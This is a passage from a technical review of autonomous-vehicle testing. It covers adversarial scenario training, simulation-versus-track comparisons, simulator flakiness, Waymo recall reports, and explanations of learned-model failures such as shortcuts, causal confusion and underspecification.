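J_k is the total reward the policy can expect if the adversary takes path k. Paths with a lower J_k harm the policy more and are more likely to be picked. The temperature τ controls how strongly the program favours these paths. Near τ = 0 it always picks the most harmful path, and at high values it picks almost at random. The policy learned best at a moderate value, 0.1. Training only on the worst case gave poorer results, probably because the adversary overwhelmed the policy early on.

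The researchers tested each policy in ordinary recorded traffic and against four kinds of adversary. The table shows crash rates averaged over six learning algorithms. CAT is an earlier method that looks for likely collisions, and SAGE is another traffic generator.

| Test traffic | Trained on recorded traffic only | Trained with CAT | Trained with ADV-0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recorded | 20.9% | 18.3% | 15.9% |
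| Rule-based adversary | 31.0% | 26.1% | 21.7% |
| SAGE | 33.9% | 30.7% | 26.3% |
| CAT | 36.8% | 31.3% | 27.1% |
| ADV-0 | 37.4% | 33.2% | 28.9% |

The last row is the weakest evidence for ADV-0, because its policy had trained against the same adversary. Across the other rows, that policy's average crash rate was 22.8%, compared with 30.7% for the policy trained only on recorded traffic.

Testing a retrained policy with a different scenario generator matters because the policy can adapt to the patterns of the one it trained with. *Steerable Adversarial Scenario Generation through Test-Time Preference Alignment* (2025), which introduced SAGE, reports that policies tended to have the fewest collisions in scenarios from the generator they had trained with. A developer who tested a policy only with that generator would overestimate how much the retraining had fixed.

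The ADV-0 paper also tested policies on rare, dangerous situations from real recordings held out of training. In traffic that reacted to the policy, the shortest time to a potential collision averaged 0.99 seconds after training with ADV-0 and 0.59 seconds after training on recorded traffic only. These policies did not process camera images, so the improvement is in how they respond to other vehicles, not in how well they detect them.

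## Whether simulated failures occur in the physical world

Most of the repairs in the previous section raised scores in simulation or on recorded data. These gains matter only if the simulated failures also happen to physical vehicles. The most direct check is to stage a simulated test case on a closed track, but few researchers have done this because it is slow and expensive.

### A hesitating pedestrian on a test track

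In *Formal Scenario-Based Testing of Autonomous Vehicles*, Fremont, Kim and colleagues (2020) checked whether simulated failures also occur in the physical world, using GoMentum Station, a test site in California. They built a detailed copy of the site's streets in the LGSVL simulator, then ran the Apollo 3.5 driving stack both in the simulator and in a Lincoln MKZ on the real streets. Apollo used deep neural networks to detect obstacles in lidar data.

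In the scenario, the car turns right at a junction while a pedestrian crosses its path. The pedestrian sets off 7 to 15 seconds after the car, walks 4 to 7 m, stops for 1 to 3 seconds and then walks on. The specification requires the centre of the car to stay more than 2.5 m from the pedestrian. The front bumper is 2.1 m from the car's centre, so a violation in front of the car is at best a near miss. The side is 0.95 m from the centre, so a violation there can leave more than a metre of space.

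About 2% of 1,294 simulated test cases violated the specification. The researchers chose seven cases to repeat on a track, where a motorized platform pulled a dummy pedestrian across the road. Two of the seven had been failures in simulation, both from the same cluster. Other failures, in which the pedestrian set off late, were harder to reproduce with the track equipment. Eight people needed half a day to set up the test and another half day for about 25 runs.

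| Test cases, by result in simulation | Track runs | Unsafe track runs |
|---|---|---|
| Two that failed | 8 | 5 |
| Three that passed, with failures under similar conditions | 10 | 1 |
| Two that passed, with no failures under similar conditions | 5 | 0 |

In one of the five unsafe runs in the top row, the car hit the dummy. The car had braked at first, then repeatedly crept forward while the dummy stood still. The unsafe run in the middle row was a very near miss. The car came within 1.94 m of the dummy, compared with a minimum of 5.85 m in simulation.

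Fremont and colleagues replayed the recorded data to find the likely causes of the six unsafe runs. They attribute the collision to a perception failure, in which Apollo did not detect the dummy for at least a second. In another run, Apollo wrongly predicted that the pedestrian would walk around the car. The other four were planning failures, in which Apollo kept switching between giving way and going first.

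Only the perception failure clearly involves a learned component. The causes given for the failures are hypotheses, because the researchers did not rerun the tests with correct detections or predictions. They also give no causes for the simulated failures, so the simulator may have predicted an unsafe run for the wrong reason.

### How much 23 runs can show

On the track, scenarios that had failed in simulation were unsafe in 5 of 8 runs (62.5%), and scenarios that had succeeded in simulation were safe in 14 of 15 (93.3%). The 95% confidence intervals, calculated with the Clopper-Pearson method, are 24% to 91% for the failures and 68% to 99.8% for the successes.

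The experiment supports using simulation to choose track tests, but not strongly, because its 23 runs are repeats of only seven test cases. If all the runs were independent, a difference this large between the two groups would arise by chance less than 1% of the time. Both simulated failures produced at least one unsafe run, as did one of the five simulated successes. If simulation had no bearing on which three of the seven cases went wrong on the track, both simulated failures would be among those three one time in seven.

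It also cannot show how many physical failures the simulator misses. Suppose that 5% of the cases that pass in simulation are unsafe on the track. The missed failures would make up 4.9% of all cases, and the failures found would make up 1.25% (62.5% of the 2% that fail in simulation). The simulator would have found only a fifth of the physical failures. Five safe runs of the two cases in the bottom row cannot rule this out, because they are compatible with a failure rate of up to about 45%.

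### Different paths in simulation and on the track

Part of the mismatch came from starting the dummy by hand. The platform could not start automatically, so someone counted down from the moment the car moved and then triggered it. To remove this error, Fremont and colleagues simulated four track runs five more times each, using the actual timings from the track.

They compared the car's paths using two measures. The Skorokhod distance is the worst mismatch between two journeys, counting one metre the same as one second. A score of 5 can mean that the car was 5 m out of place at one point, or 5 seconds early or late. Dynamic time warping lines up the two journeys in time, then averages the distance between them.

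| Measure | Track compared with simulation | Identical simulations compared with each other |
|---|---|---|
| Skorokhod distance | 5.1 to 10.9 | 1.1 to 3.7 |
| Dynamic time warping | 0.9 to 1.4 | 0.2 to 0.4 |

The simulated and physical cars followed broadly similar paths, about a metre apart on average, but at some point they were much farther apart. The simulated car turned more sharply, possibly because the simulator did not accurately model a slight uphill slope.

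Engineers could transfer a safety guarantee from simulation to the track if the Skorokhod distance between the two runs were small enough. Roughly speaking, it must be smaller than the safety margin in the simulated run. The largest margin among the seven chosen cases was 3.45 m and the smallest distance was 5.1, so none of them met this condition.

The right-hand column shows that simulated results can vary when the same run is repeated. LGSVL gives the same output for the same input, so the variation must come from Apollo or from the timing of its connection to the simulator. One of the two simulated failures violated the specification by only 0.27 m. Repeated simulations of one of its track runs differed by 0.37 m on average, so the violation might not have occurred in a second simulation.

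### A model car in four kinds of test

In *A Multi-Modality Evaluation of the Reality Gap in Autonomous Driving Systems*, Lambertenghi, Flores Valdez and Stocco (2025) later separated errors in the simulated images from errors in the simulated motion. They drove a small car around an indoor track and a simulated copy of the track. They also tested the physical car with simulated sensor data as it moved around the room, and with real sensor data that had simulated objects added.

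The study tested two driving systems. The first was an end-to-end neural network that steered from camera images and had trained on 50 laps of the physical track. The second was a modular system that used a depth sensor, a hand-written method for grouping points into obstacles, and a conventional planner. Both succeeded in every run with obstacles on straight sections. The table shows how many runs failed in two other settings.

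| System and setting | Physical | Simulated | Physical car, simulated sensor data | Physical car, real sensor data with simulated objects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| End-to-end, obstacles near a bend | 0 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| Modular, obstacles near a bend | 4 of 8 | 0 of 8 | 2 of 8 | 4 of 8 |
| End-to-end, unfamiliar room | 3 of 3 | 0 of 3 | – | 3 of 3 |
| Modular, unfamiliar room | 0 of 3 | 0 of 3 | – | 0 of 3 |

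The end-to-end network's simulated failures near the bend were false alarms. They persisted with the physical car's motion but disappeared with real images, so the rendered images must have caused them. The network had never trained on rendered images, which is probably why it failed on them. A developer who relied on the simulator would have tried to repair a fault that the physical car did not have.

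The opposite error occurred in the unfamiliar room, where the network left the track in all three physical runs but completed all three simulated ones. Lambertenghi and colleagues suggest that the simulator did not reproduce the visual changes that caused the network to fail in the real room.

The modular system's failures near the bend came from perception. When the researchers gave its planner the true positions of the obstacles, all eight physical runs succeeded. The simulated depth data was too clean to cause the same errors. The perception software was hand-written, and the same kind of software lost track of parked cars in the later tests with a full-size Passat.

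These numbers are small too. A difference as large as 5 of 5 against 0 of 5 would occur by chance less than 1% of the time, but 4 of 8 against 0 of 8 would occur about 8% of the time. The simulated car also travelled 30% too far in the forward-driving tests, and the radius of its left turns was 45% too small. Yet with true obstacle positions, its path stayed close to the physical car's, so the sensor data mattered more than the motion in these tests.

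### Simulator faults

A false alarm is a simulated failure that does not reveal a fault in the driving system. Some false alarms come from bugs in the simulator, like the three that DriveFuzz found in CARLA. *Evaluating the Impact of Flaky Simulators on Testing Autonomous Driving Systems* (Amini, Naseri and Nejati, 2023) describes a simple CARLA driving program that completed a test normally. When the researchers repeated the test, the car suddenly became unstable, left the road, crossed into a car park and crashed into a building.

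The oracle can be faulty even when the motion is realistic. Osikowicz, McMinn and Shin point out in *Simulation Nondeterminism and Its Impact on Flaky Tests for Autonomous Driving Systems* that CARLA 0.9.15 has a known bug in its collision-detection code.

Repeating a test in another simulator can reveal such errors. *Simulator Ensembles for Trustworthy Autonomous Driving Systems Testing* (2025) shows a lane-keeping network that fails on a road in two simulators but passes on the same road in a third. A failure is more credible when simulators agree on it, but a disagreement does not show which simulator is right. A simulator without bugs can also be wrong because its images differ from real ones, as happened with the model car's network.

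### Runs that do not repeat

Software engineers call a test flaky if it sometimes passes and sometimes fails although nothing has changed. Amini and colleagues measured flakiness in five combinations of simulator and driving system, using the simulators CARLA and BeamNG. Between 1% and 74% of tests were flaky, depending on the combination and the requirement. The lowest rate came from a setup that tested only lane keeping.

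Osikowicz and colleagues ran the TransFuser++ driving policy ten times on each of the 220 Bench2Drive routes in CARLA. On 96 routes, or 43.6%, the number of infractions of at least one type changed between runs. They call such routes flaky, which is broader than a change from pass to fail because a route with one collision in the first run and two in the second also counts. In MetaDrive, a simpler simulator, 3 of 1,000 test cases were flaky, but those tests used a different driving system and easier traffic.

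In one flaky CARLA route, a car on the right cuts in. In some runs, it accelerates past the ego vehicle before cutting in, and the collision is so severe that the ego vehicle cannot continue. In others, it cuts in while still behind, and the ego vehicle recovers from a milder collision. Small early differences between runs grow until the policy faces what is effectively a different cut-in.

Flakiness also affects the collisions that fuzzers find. *DeFT* (Huai, Chen and colleagues, 2026) took 658 test cases from eight published test generators in which Apollo collided with something, and repeated each case nine times. In any one round of repeats, 86% to 91% of the collisions happened again, but only 471 (71.6%) happened in every round. Some of this decline is the same selection effect as in VLATest's repeats of successful runs, because only cases that ended in a collision on the first run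 were repeated.

A collision that occurs in only some simulation runs can still reveal a real fault. In an example from Huai and colleagues, Apollo turned left from a lane meant for driving straight on and hit a car waiting at a red light. It avoided the collision in 16 of 20 runs. Apollo's planner always produces the same plan from the same input, but that input varies because Apollo's modules exchange messages at slightly different times in each run. Message timing varies in a physical car too, and the planner should never choose that turn.

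Discarding every flaky test would therefore lose genuine failures. To keep them, Huai and colleagues recorded the messages that reached the planner before each collision and replayed them. The planner produced the same faulty plan in every replay of all 658 collisions. Engineers can use these replays to check whether a change to the planner removes the mistake, but the replays do not show whether the original messages were realistic.

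Flakiness also hides failures. If a test case leads to a collision in 20% of runs, a single run misses it 80% of the time, and ten runs all miss it 11% of the time. Amini and colleagues ran each random test several times and kept the worst result. They found between 12 and 888 more failures than with single runs, depending on the setup.

Crashes that no driver could have avoided, such as those after a very late cut-in, are another kind of false alarm. They may be physically accurate and happen in every run, so neither a better simulator nor more runs will remove them. The simulated failures at GoMentum were probably avoidable, because the car passed both test cases in at least one track run.

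### Cheap and expensive simulators

Simulators also differ in how much they simplify. A low-fidelity simulator gives the driving software the true positions of objects and moves the car according to a simple formula. A high-fidelity simulator generates sensor data and models the car's physics in detail, which takes longer. In *SimFusion*, Sorokin, Dinler and colleagues (2026) ran 592 test cases in both kinds of simulator, using a small version of Autoware and a motion planner called FrenetiX.

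The two simulators produced the same result in 78.5% of cases for Autoware and 62.3% for FrenetiX, but nearly all of these matching results were passes. Of the failures in the low-fidelity simulator, only 6.5% for Autoware and 9.3% for FrenetiX also occurred in the high-fidelity one. Of the failures in the high-fidelity simulator, 11.3% for Autoware and 25.4% for FrenetiX also occurred in the low-fidelity one.

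These figures are not entirely consistent. The shares of confirmed and detected failures imply that overall agreement was 62% for Autoware and 78.5% for FrenetiX, the reverse of what the paper reports. They also imply more false alarms than missed failures, but the paper's text describes the opposite. Either way, a failure in one simulator was usually not a failure in the other.

Sorokin and colleagues ran six searches for cut-in failures using only the low-fidelity simulator. Each search ran about 610 tests, and none found a failure that also occurred in CARLA. Searches run in CARLA found an average of 129 failures in 320 tests.

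SimFusion uses two simulators, one of which needs less compute than the other. A classifier trained on paired runs estimates the probability that the two will agree on a new test case. If the probability is above 0.8, SimFusion runs the case in the simulator that needs less compute. Otherwise, it uses the one that needs more. With the same time budget, SimFusion found 2.1 times as many confirmed failures as searching only in the simulator that needs more compute.

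The method still missed many failures. The researchers reran a sample of cases that had passed in the less computationally demanding simulator, this time using the more demanding one, and 20% failed in the Autoware emergency-braking scenario and 16% failed with FrenetiX. "Confirmed" means only that a second simulator also produced the failure, and nobody tested these cases with a physical car.

### Recalls of driverless taxis

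Vehicles in service provide evidence that does not depend on a simulator. In the United States, manufacturers must report safety defects to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA). A recall of an automated vehicle is often a software update. Waymo, which operates driverless taxis, filed the four reports in the table. The vehicle counts include every vehicle that ran the affected software, whether or not it failed.

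| Recall | Vehicles | Did the car recognize the hazard? | Explanation in the report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gates and chains, May 2025 | 1,212 | Not stated | Poor detection or a poor response to it |
| School buses, December 2025 | 3,067 | Yes | Changed predictions made the car think it was in the way |
| Flooded roads, May 2026 | 3,791 | Yes | The car slowed but did not stop |
| Freeway construction zones, July 2026 | 3,871 | Not always | Wrong priorities, failure to recognize the zone, or both |

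The first report, Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E-034* to NHTSA (2025), covers 16 collisions between 2022 and 2024 with gates, chains and similar barriers, none of which caused injuries. These resemble the collisions with unfamiliar obstacles in Fail2Drive. Researchers there could sometimes tell whether a collision came from a missed detection or a bad plan, but the recall report does not distinguish between the two.

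According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), Waymo's cars slowed or stopped for a school bus with flashing red lights, then sometimes drove on before the lights went off. The software had long included a feature that keeps the car from blocking buses and other priority vehicles. A release in August 2025 changed how the software predicted other road users' intentions. After that, the software sometimes classified the car as blocking the bus and moved it out of the way.

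The car had recognized the bus, so its detector would have passed a test. The failure required both the old feature and the new predictions, like the chains of errors that Pham and colleagues found in Apollo. No collisions resulted, but Waymo received 12 traffic citations. The regulator, NHTSA, opened its investigation with *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025), which lists media reports as the reason and describes only the car's outward behaviour.

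In the flooding case, an unoccupied Waymo taxi on a road with a 40 mph limit detected water that it might not be able to cross, but only slowed down and kept driving. The taxi therefore detected the hazard, at least in part, but responded wrongly. This outwardly resembles UniAD's collisions with vehicles it had detected, but NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) does not specify whether a learned planner or a hand-written rule made the taxi continue. Waymo's first remedy was to restrict where and when its taxis operate.

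The construction-zone failures are the closest match to a simulated test. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) describes six events in Phoenix in which taxis drove past signs closing a freeway ramp without recognizing them. A month later, seven taxis in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into closed lanes. In Fail2Drive, some policies also failed at construction sites, especially when the cones or the main warning sign were missing. But cones were present in the Bay Area events, and the recall report does not establish whether the taxis failed to recognize the zone or gave too much weight to avoiding other hazards.

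In all four reports, the field for the cause of the defect is empty or marked as not reported, although the school bus report includes an explanation elsewhere. None of them states whether the faulty part was a neural network. Even the new prediction method in the school bus case could be learned, hand-written or a mixture. The reports therefore confirm that deployed vehicles, like simulated ones, fail at detection, prediction and response, but we cannot tell from them how many of these failures come from learned parts.

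The reports also do not mention whether Waymo had seen any of these failures in simulation. An investigator who had the vehicles' logs could rerun each event with correct detections and then with correct predictions, as Wan and colleagues did for Apollo.

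## Explanations of why learned systems fail on these scenes

Waymo's recall reports describe what its taxis did wrong but rarely explain why. When a failure comes from a learned component, researchers usually give one of four explanations: the training data lacked similar scenes, the model relied on a shortcut, a policy trained by imitation treated an effect of the expert's action as its cause, or the model's decision boundary was slightly wrong, even for familiar scenes. Each explanation calls for a different repair. None applies to the logic errors in Apollo and Autoware, which engineers can correct in the code.

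### Missing data

Training adjusts a network's weights to reduce its average error over the training set. Scenes that make up 0.1% of the set barely affect that average, so a network can handle them badly and still have a low average error. If rarity causes the failures, they should occur in scenes with few training examples and disappear when engineers add more.

Boeing's taxiing network fits this explanation well, since retraining on varied images fixed its trouble with dim light and shadows. *What Probing Reveals about Autonomous Driving* (2026) cites a 2024 study of driving policies in which adding rare scenarios helped more than adding randomly chosen ones.

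Rare scenes accumulate slowly in recordings of ordinary driving. Naumann, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Data Scaling Laws for End-to-End Autonomous Driving*, trained a simple end-to-end policy on between 16 and 8,192 hours of recordings. Lane changes made up only 3% of the data, or about half an hour of the smallest set and 250 hours of the largest, and most dangerous situations are far rarer than lane changes. *DriveVLA-W0* (2025) describes the gains from more data as roughly log-linear, so doubling the data from 4,096 to 8,192 hours improves the scores about as much as doubling it from 16 to 32.

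Some failures persist even when training data is available. More images of the runway crossing could not reveal its hidden markings, and the driving model in *RefineDrive* failed in scenes for which its training data included a human driver's path.

### Shortcuts

A shortcut is a cue that predicts the right answer in training but is not what makes the answer right. In *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, for example, Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020) trained a small network to tell stars from moons, using images in which the stars were always at the top right or bottom left and the moons at the top left or bottom right. The network did very well on new images of the same kind, but when position no longer matched shape, it did no better than guessing.

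People would sort these images by shape. But a rule based on position fits the training images equally well, and so does one that counts white pixels, because the moons are smaller. More images of the same kind would not help, since all three rules would fit those too. Large collections of photographs have similar patterns. For example, cows usually stand on grass, and networks often fail to recognize a cow on a beach.

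If a model relies on a shortcut, removing the cue should make it fail even in an easy scene. PlanT 2.0's crashes at construction sites without cones match this prediction, but its training data had no such sites, which could also explain the crashes. Its full swerve around a construction site beside the road is better evidence of a shortcut, since the cue triggered a manoeuvre that the situation did not require.

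Robot policies use shortcuts even after training on very large data sets. In *Shortcut Learning in Generalist Robot Policies*, Xing, Luo and colleagues (2025) tested three policies trained on Open X-Embodiment, a collection of over a million robot recordings. When told to put a spoon on a towel, all three policies picked up a Coke can instead. The Coke can task appears in only one part of the collection, and the test scene probably looked like the recordings in that part.

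In another experiment, they trained the π0 policy on one task filmed from viewpoint A and a second task filmed from viewpoint B. When they asked for the second task with the camera at viewpoint A, the robot performed the first.

Xing and colleagues calculate how strongly the viewpoint gives away the task. They consider two equally large sub-datasets that have no viewpoints or tasks in common:

I = 4 / (H + 4)

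I is 1 if the viewpoint reveals the task completely and 0 if it reveals nothing about the task. H is the total variety of viewpoints and tasks within the two sub-datasets, measured in bits. If each sub-dataset has one viewpoint and one task, H = 0 and I = 1. If each has four equally common viewpoints and four equally common tasks, the two sets of viewpoints and two sets of tasks contribute 2 bits each, so H = 8 and I = 0.33. Collecting more recordings from the same viewpoints leaves I unchanged, because the formula does not include the number of recordings. Filming the same tasks from shared viewpoints weakens the link between viewpoint and task.

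### Causal confusion

Policies that learn by imitating an expert are prone to using an effect of the expert's action as a cue for that action. *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) illustrates this with a dashboard light that comes on whenever the driver brakes. A policy that can see the dashboard may learn to brake when the light is on. It predicts the recorded driver's braking very well, but on the road the light stays off until the policy brakes, so nothing triggers the braking. A policy that can't see the dashboard has to respond to whatever made the driver brake, such as a pedestrian.

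A car's past movement can mislead a policy in the same way, because drivers mostly keep doing what they were doing a moment ago. *Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories* (2020) calls this the copycat problem.

De Haan and colleagues cite an experiment in Grand Theft Auto V that compared driving policies with and without access to the car's past positions. The policy with access matched held-out expert data better, but it drove about half as far and averaged 6.5 collisions, compared with 3.4 for the other. Collision counts varied widely, but human interventions also more than doubled. In de Haan and colleagues' own tests on simple control tasks and video games, policies given information about the previous action either needed many more demonstrations to perform as well as policies without it or never matched them.

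A driving policy can easily learn to rely on the car's own speed, because about 75% of nuScenes, a widely used set of driving recordings, is straight driving, where continuing at the current speed is usually right. Tang, Feng and colleagues (2025), in *Decoupling Scene Perception and Ego Status*, gave false speed readings to the VAD policy and to their own model, AdaptiveAD, which makes one of its two plans without using the car's motion to interpret the scene. The table shows the average distance from the human driver's path on nuScenes and the success rate in the closed-loop test Bench2Drive.

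| Speed reading | VAD path error | VAD success | AdaptiveAD path error | AdaptiveAD success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 0.61 m | 16.9% | 0.47 m | 19.2% |
| Half the true speed | 3.05 m | 13.2% | 2.41 m | 16.4% |
| 1.5 times the true speed | 3.22 m | 7.3% | 2.74 m | 9.5% |
| Zero | 5.54 m | 3.5% | 4.08 m | 5.8% |

Both models depend heavily on the speed reading, but this does not prove that they misuse it. Any planner needs the car's speed to work out where the car will be in three seconds, so a false reading should harm a good planner too. A better test leaves the speed correct and changes the scene. *NeuroNCAP* did this with stationary vehicles, which VAD nearly always hit. Either causal confusion or a lack of such scenes in training could explain that result.

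Naumann and colleagues left past positions out of their policy's input because a policy can use them as a shortcut to predict the future path. However, the policy still received the car's speed and acceleration, so part of this shortcut remained available.

Another remedy is to change what the policy learns to copy. Huang, Qu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Prioritizing Perception-Guided Self-Supervision* that the expert's path contains small deviations with no visible cause, which a policy links to irrelevant features of the scene. They therefore added three training targets based on the model's own perception: follow the lane's centreline, choose the right lane, and avoid the predicted paths of other road users. The table shows average success rates in Bench2Drive's merging and overtaking scenarios.

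| Training | Path error | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | 0.87 m | 14.9% |
| With centreline target | 0.78 m | 25.4% |
| With centreline and lane choice | 0.75 m | 34.1% |
| With all three targets | 0.77 m | 54.2% |
| All three targets, no imitation | 2.89 m | 33.4% |

The last model strays much farther from the expert's path than the first but succeeds more than twice as often, so copying the path closely is not enough to succeed. But the gains are only indirect evidence of causal confusion, because the new targets also teach the policy about lanes and collisions, which could improve its driving even if it had never relied on a misleading cue.

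If causal confusion is the problem, letting the policy drive during training should also help, because it is then trained on the results of its own actions. *A Failure-Driven Data Flywheel for Post-Training Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) tested this on scenarios in which driving models had failed. Further open-loop training reduced the AutoVLA model's rate of safe passage from 59.5% to 22.7%, while two rounds of closed-loop training brought it to 78.5%. The results for another model, ReCogDrive, support the explanation less clearly, because open-loop training alone raised its rate from 15.3% to 42.9%. Closed-loop training then raised it to 85.9%.

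### Errors inside the training range

Models also fail on scenes from the same range as their training data. Madan, Pfister and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarial examples within the training distribution*, rendered about half a million images of 3D objects in 11 categories. They drew the camera and light settings uniformly at random from fixed ranges. All objects had the same material and all images had the same background, so models could not use either as a shortcut.

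For each image that a network classified correctly, researchers searched within the range of camera and light settings used in training for a small change that would cause an error. The table shows how often the search succeeded and the average size of the change, as a percentage of that range.

| Network | Ordinary accuracy | Error found by moving camera | Average change | Error found by changing lights | Average change |
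|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 75% | 71% | 1.83% | 42% | 6.52% |
| ResNet-18, pretrained | 76% | 58% | 1.79% | 36% | 5.36% |
| Anti-aliased network | 82% | 45% | 2.32% | 40% | 7.03% |
| Vision transformer (ViT) | 58% | 85% | 1.34% | 65% | 4.63% |

The networks' low accuracy on random images makes these results less surprising. ResNet-18 gets a quarter of random images wrong, so many of the images it gets right must be close to ones it gets wrong. The less accurate networks in the table also had more errors that could be reached by moving the camera.

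A scene inside the training range can also be far from any training example. An image with a single light has 21 parameters. Covering every combination of high and low values would take about two million images per object, but Madan and colleagues used 1,000. Some of these errors may therefore come from gaps between the training examples.

The errors had no clear pattern, and upside-down objects were no harder to classify than upright ones. These networks had seen every orientation equally often during training, while the classifiers that had trouble with overturned vehicles had trained mostly on upright objects. This supports the explanation that those classifiers had trouble because their training data included too few overturned objects.

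Madan and colleagues also trained networks to separate two groups of points, each point a list of 20 to 500 numbers. Unless the training set was extremely large, even networks with over 99% accuracy misclassified points close to almost every point they classified correctly. Adding 20,000 of these misclassified points to a training set of 100,000 did not help. The errors formed a connected region next to the border between the groups, so the learned boundary was slightly misplaced rather than jagged. They could not check whether the same is true of the rendered images.

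### Equal scores, different failures

Training usually starts from random weights, so training the same network twice on the same data gives two different models. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, call a training process underspecified if it can produce many models that score equally well on ordinary test data but behave differently elsewhere.

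The experiment used 50 copies of ResNet-50 that differed only in their random seed. It also used 30 copies of BiT, a larger network pretrained on 300 million images, which differed only in the final stage of training. The table shows average accuracy, with the standard deviation between copies in brackets.

| Test images | ResNet-50 | BiT |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary ImageNet photographs | 75.9% (0.1) | 86.2% (0.1) |
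| Pixelated | 19.7% (2.4) | 55.5% (0.8) |
| Altered contrast | 9.1% (0.8) | 46.2% (1.9) |
| Objects in unusual settings | 25.9% (0.2) | 52.0% (0.5) |

Copies of ResNet-50 trained with different random seeds were almost equally accurate on ordinary photographs but differed much more on altered ones, and a copy's accuracy on ordinary photographs was a weak predictor of its accuracy on altered ones. The choice of seed explains only a small part of the failures, though. Pixelation lowered accuracy by 56 percentage points on average, and no seed came close to making up that loss.

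Underspecification therefore complements the other explanations. If the training images fit both a rule about shape and a rule about position, chance can influence which rule a copy of the network learns. If the shortcut predicts the answer better than the intended cue, all copies will tend to learn the shortcut. Testers can train several copies to help distinguish these cases. If all the copies fail on the same scenes, as five copies of a taxiing network did in one region, the failures probably share a cause, such as missing data or a shortcut.

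A network's random starting weights can matter a great deal. For one network trained on lists of 20 numbers, Madan and colleagues' search found an error near only 14% of correct points. When they retrained the network from different starting weights, the search found an error near 99% of them.

### Telling the explanations apart

A tester can compare these explanations by adding data, removing a cue and sampling inside the training range.

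| Explanation | Add examples of the failing scenes | Remove the suspected cue | Sample inside the training range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missing data | Failures largely disappear | Little effect | Failures mostly where examples are sparse |
| Shortcut | Helps only if the cue no longer predicts the answer | Easy scenes fail | Few failures |
| Causal confusion | More expert recordings help little | Retraining without the cue improves driving | Good scores on recordings, poor closed-loop driving |
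| Misplaced boundary | Errors remain near the new examples | No consistent effect | Errors close to many correct cases |

Suppose a policy crashes at construction sites without cones. An engineer could retrain one copy on 1,000 more sites with cones and another on 1,000 sites without them. If both copies improve equally, the policy probably needed more construction sites of any kind. If only the second improves, the policy may have relied on the cones, or it may have lacked examples of sites without them. To find out which, the engineer can put cones where they should not affect the driving. If the policy swerves around them, it is using cones as a shortcut.

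Identifying causal confusion requires removing the cue from training as well as testing, as in the Grand Theft Auto V experiment. Having less information helped there, which missing data would not explain.

Testers can sample conditions inside the training range only if they know that range, which is possible with simulated training data but difficult with road recordings. Boeing's best retrained network still failed in some runs under conditions its training images covered, so unfamiliar weather or lighting cannot explain those failures.

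### Larger models and pretraining

One objection is that these are weaknesses of small models, and larger ones pretrained on more data will overcome them. Some evidence supports this. BiT lost 31 points on pixelated images, while ResNet-50 lost 56. Naumann and colleagues also found that a larger policy improved faster once it had plenty of data.

However, models that perform better on average still have the underlying problems. BiT's copies still differed far more on altered photographs than on ordinary ones. *Lost in Translation* (2024) shows that DINOv2 and OpenCLIP, two large pretrained image models, can change their answers when an image shifts by a single pixel. Switching from convolutional networks to transformers does not solve the problem either. *OOD-CV-v2* (2023) found that transformers were more accurate on familiar images but lost about as much accuracy as convolutional networks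 when pose, texture or weather changed.

Size is a poor guide to a driving policy's performance. *BLUE* (Ling, Yang and colleagues, 2026) lists Bench2Drive results for two policies that learned from the same expert and use six cameras. HiP-AD has about 97 million trainable parameters and succeeds on 69.1% of routes, while DriveTransformer has about 646 million and succeeds on 35.0%. The two also differ in design and training labels, so the comparison shows only that other choices can matter more than size, not that size is harmful.

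Bench2Drive also reuses scenario types from training, so it reveals little about how systems handle unfamiliar scenes. On Fail2Drive's altered routes, SimLingo, which builds on a pretrained vision-language model, lost more of its performance than HiP-AD and TransFuser++ did. Gerstenecker and colleagues conclude that this kind of pretraining does not necessarily improve generalization on its own. Their conclusion is fair, but it rests mainly on one model.

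Ling and colleagues also ran SimLingo repeatedly on Bench2Drive's routes, with and without its text output. The text improved driving on 14.5% of routes, worsened it on 23.6%, and had no clear effect on the rest. They then trained a small add-on network that controls when SimLingo produces text, which raised SimLingo's success rate from 67.3% to 76.2%. The pretrained model therefore had useful abilities that it did not use reliably.

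These driving models have at most a few billion parameters, far fewer than the leading general-purpose models, so the results do not rule out larger gains from scale. Results for robot policies suggest that data variety will still matter. The policies that Xing and colleagues tested relied on shortcuts despite being trained on over a million recordings. When the researchers altered existing recordings to make each sub-dataset more varied and more similar to the others, π0 relied less on shortcuts, both in simulation and on a physical robot.
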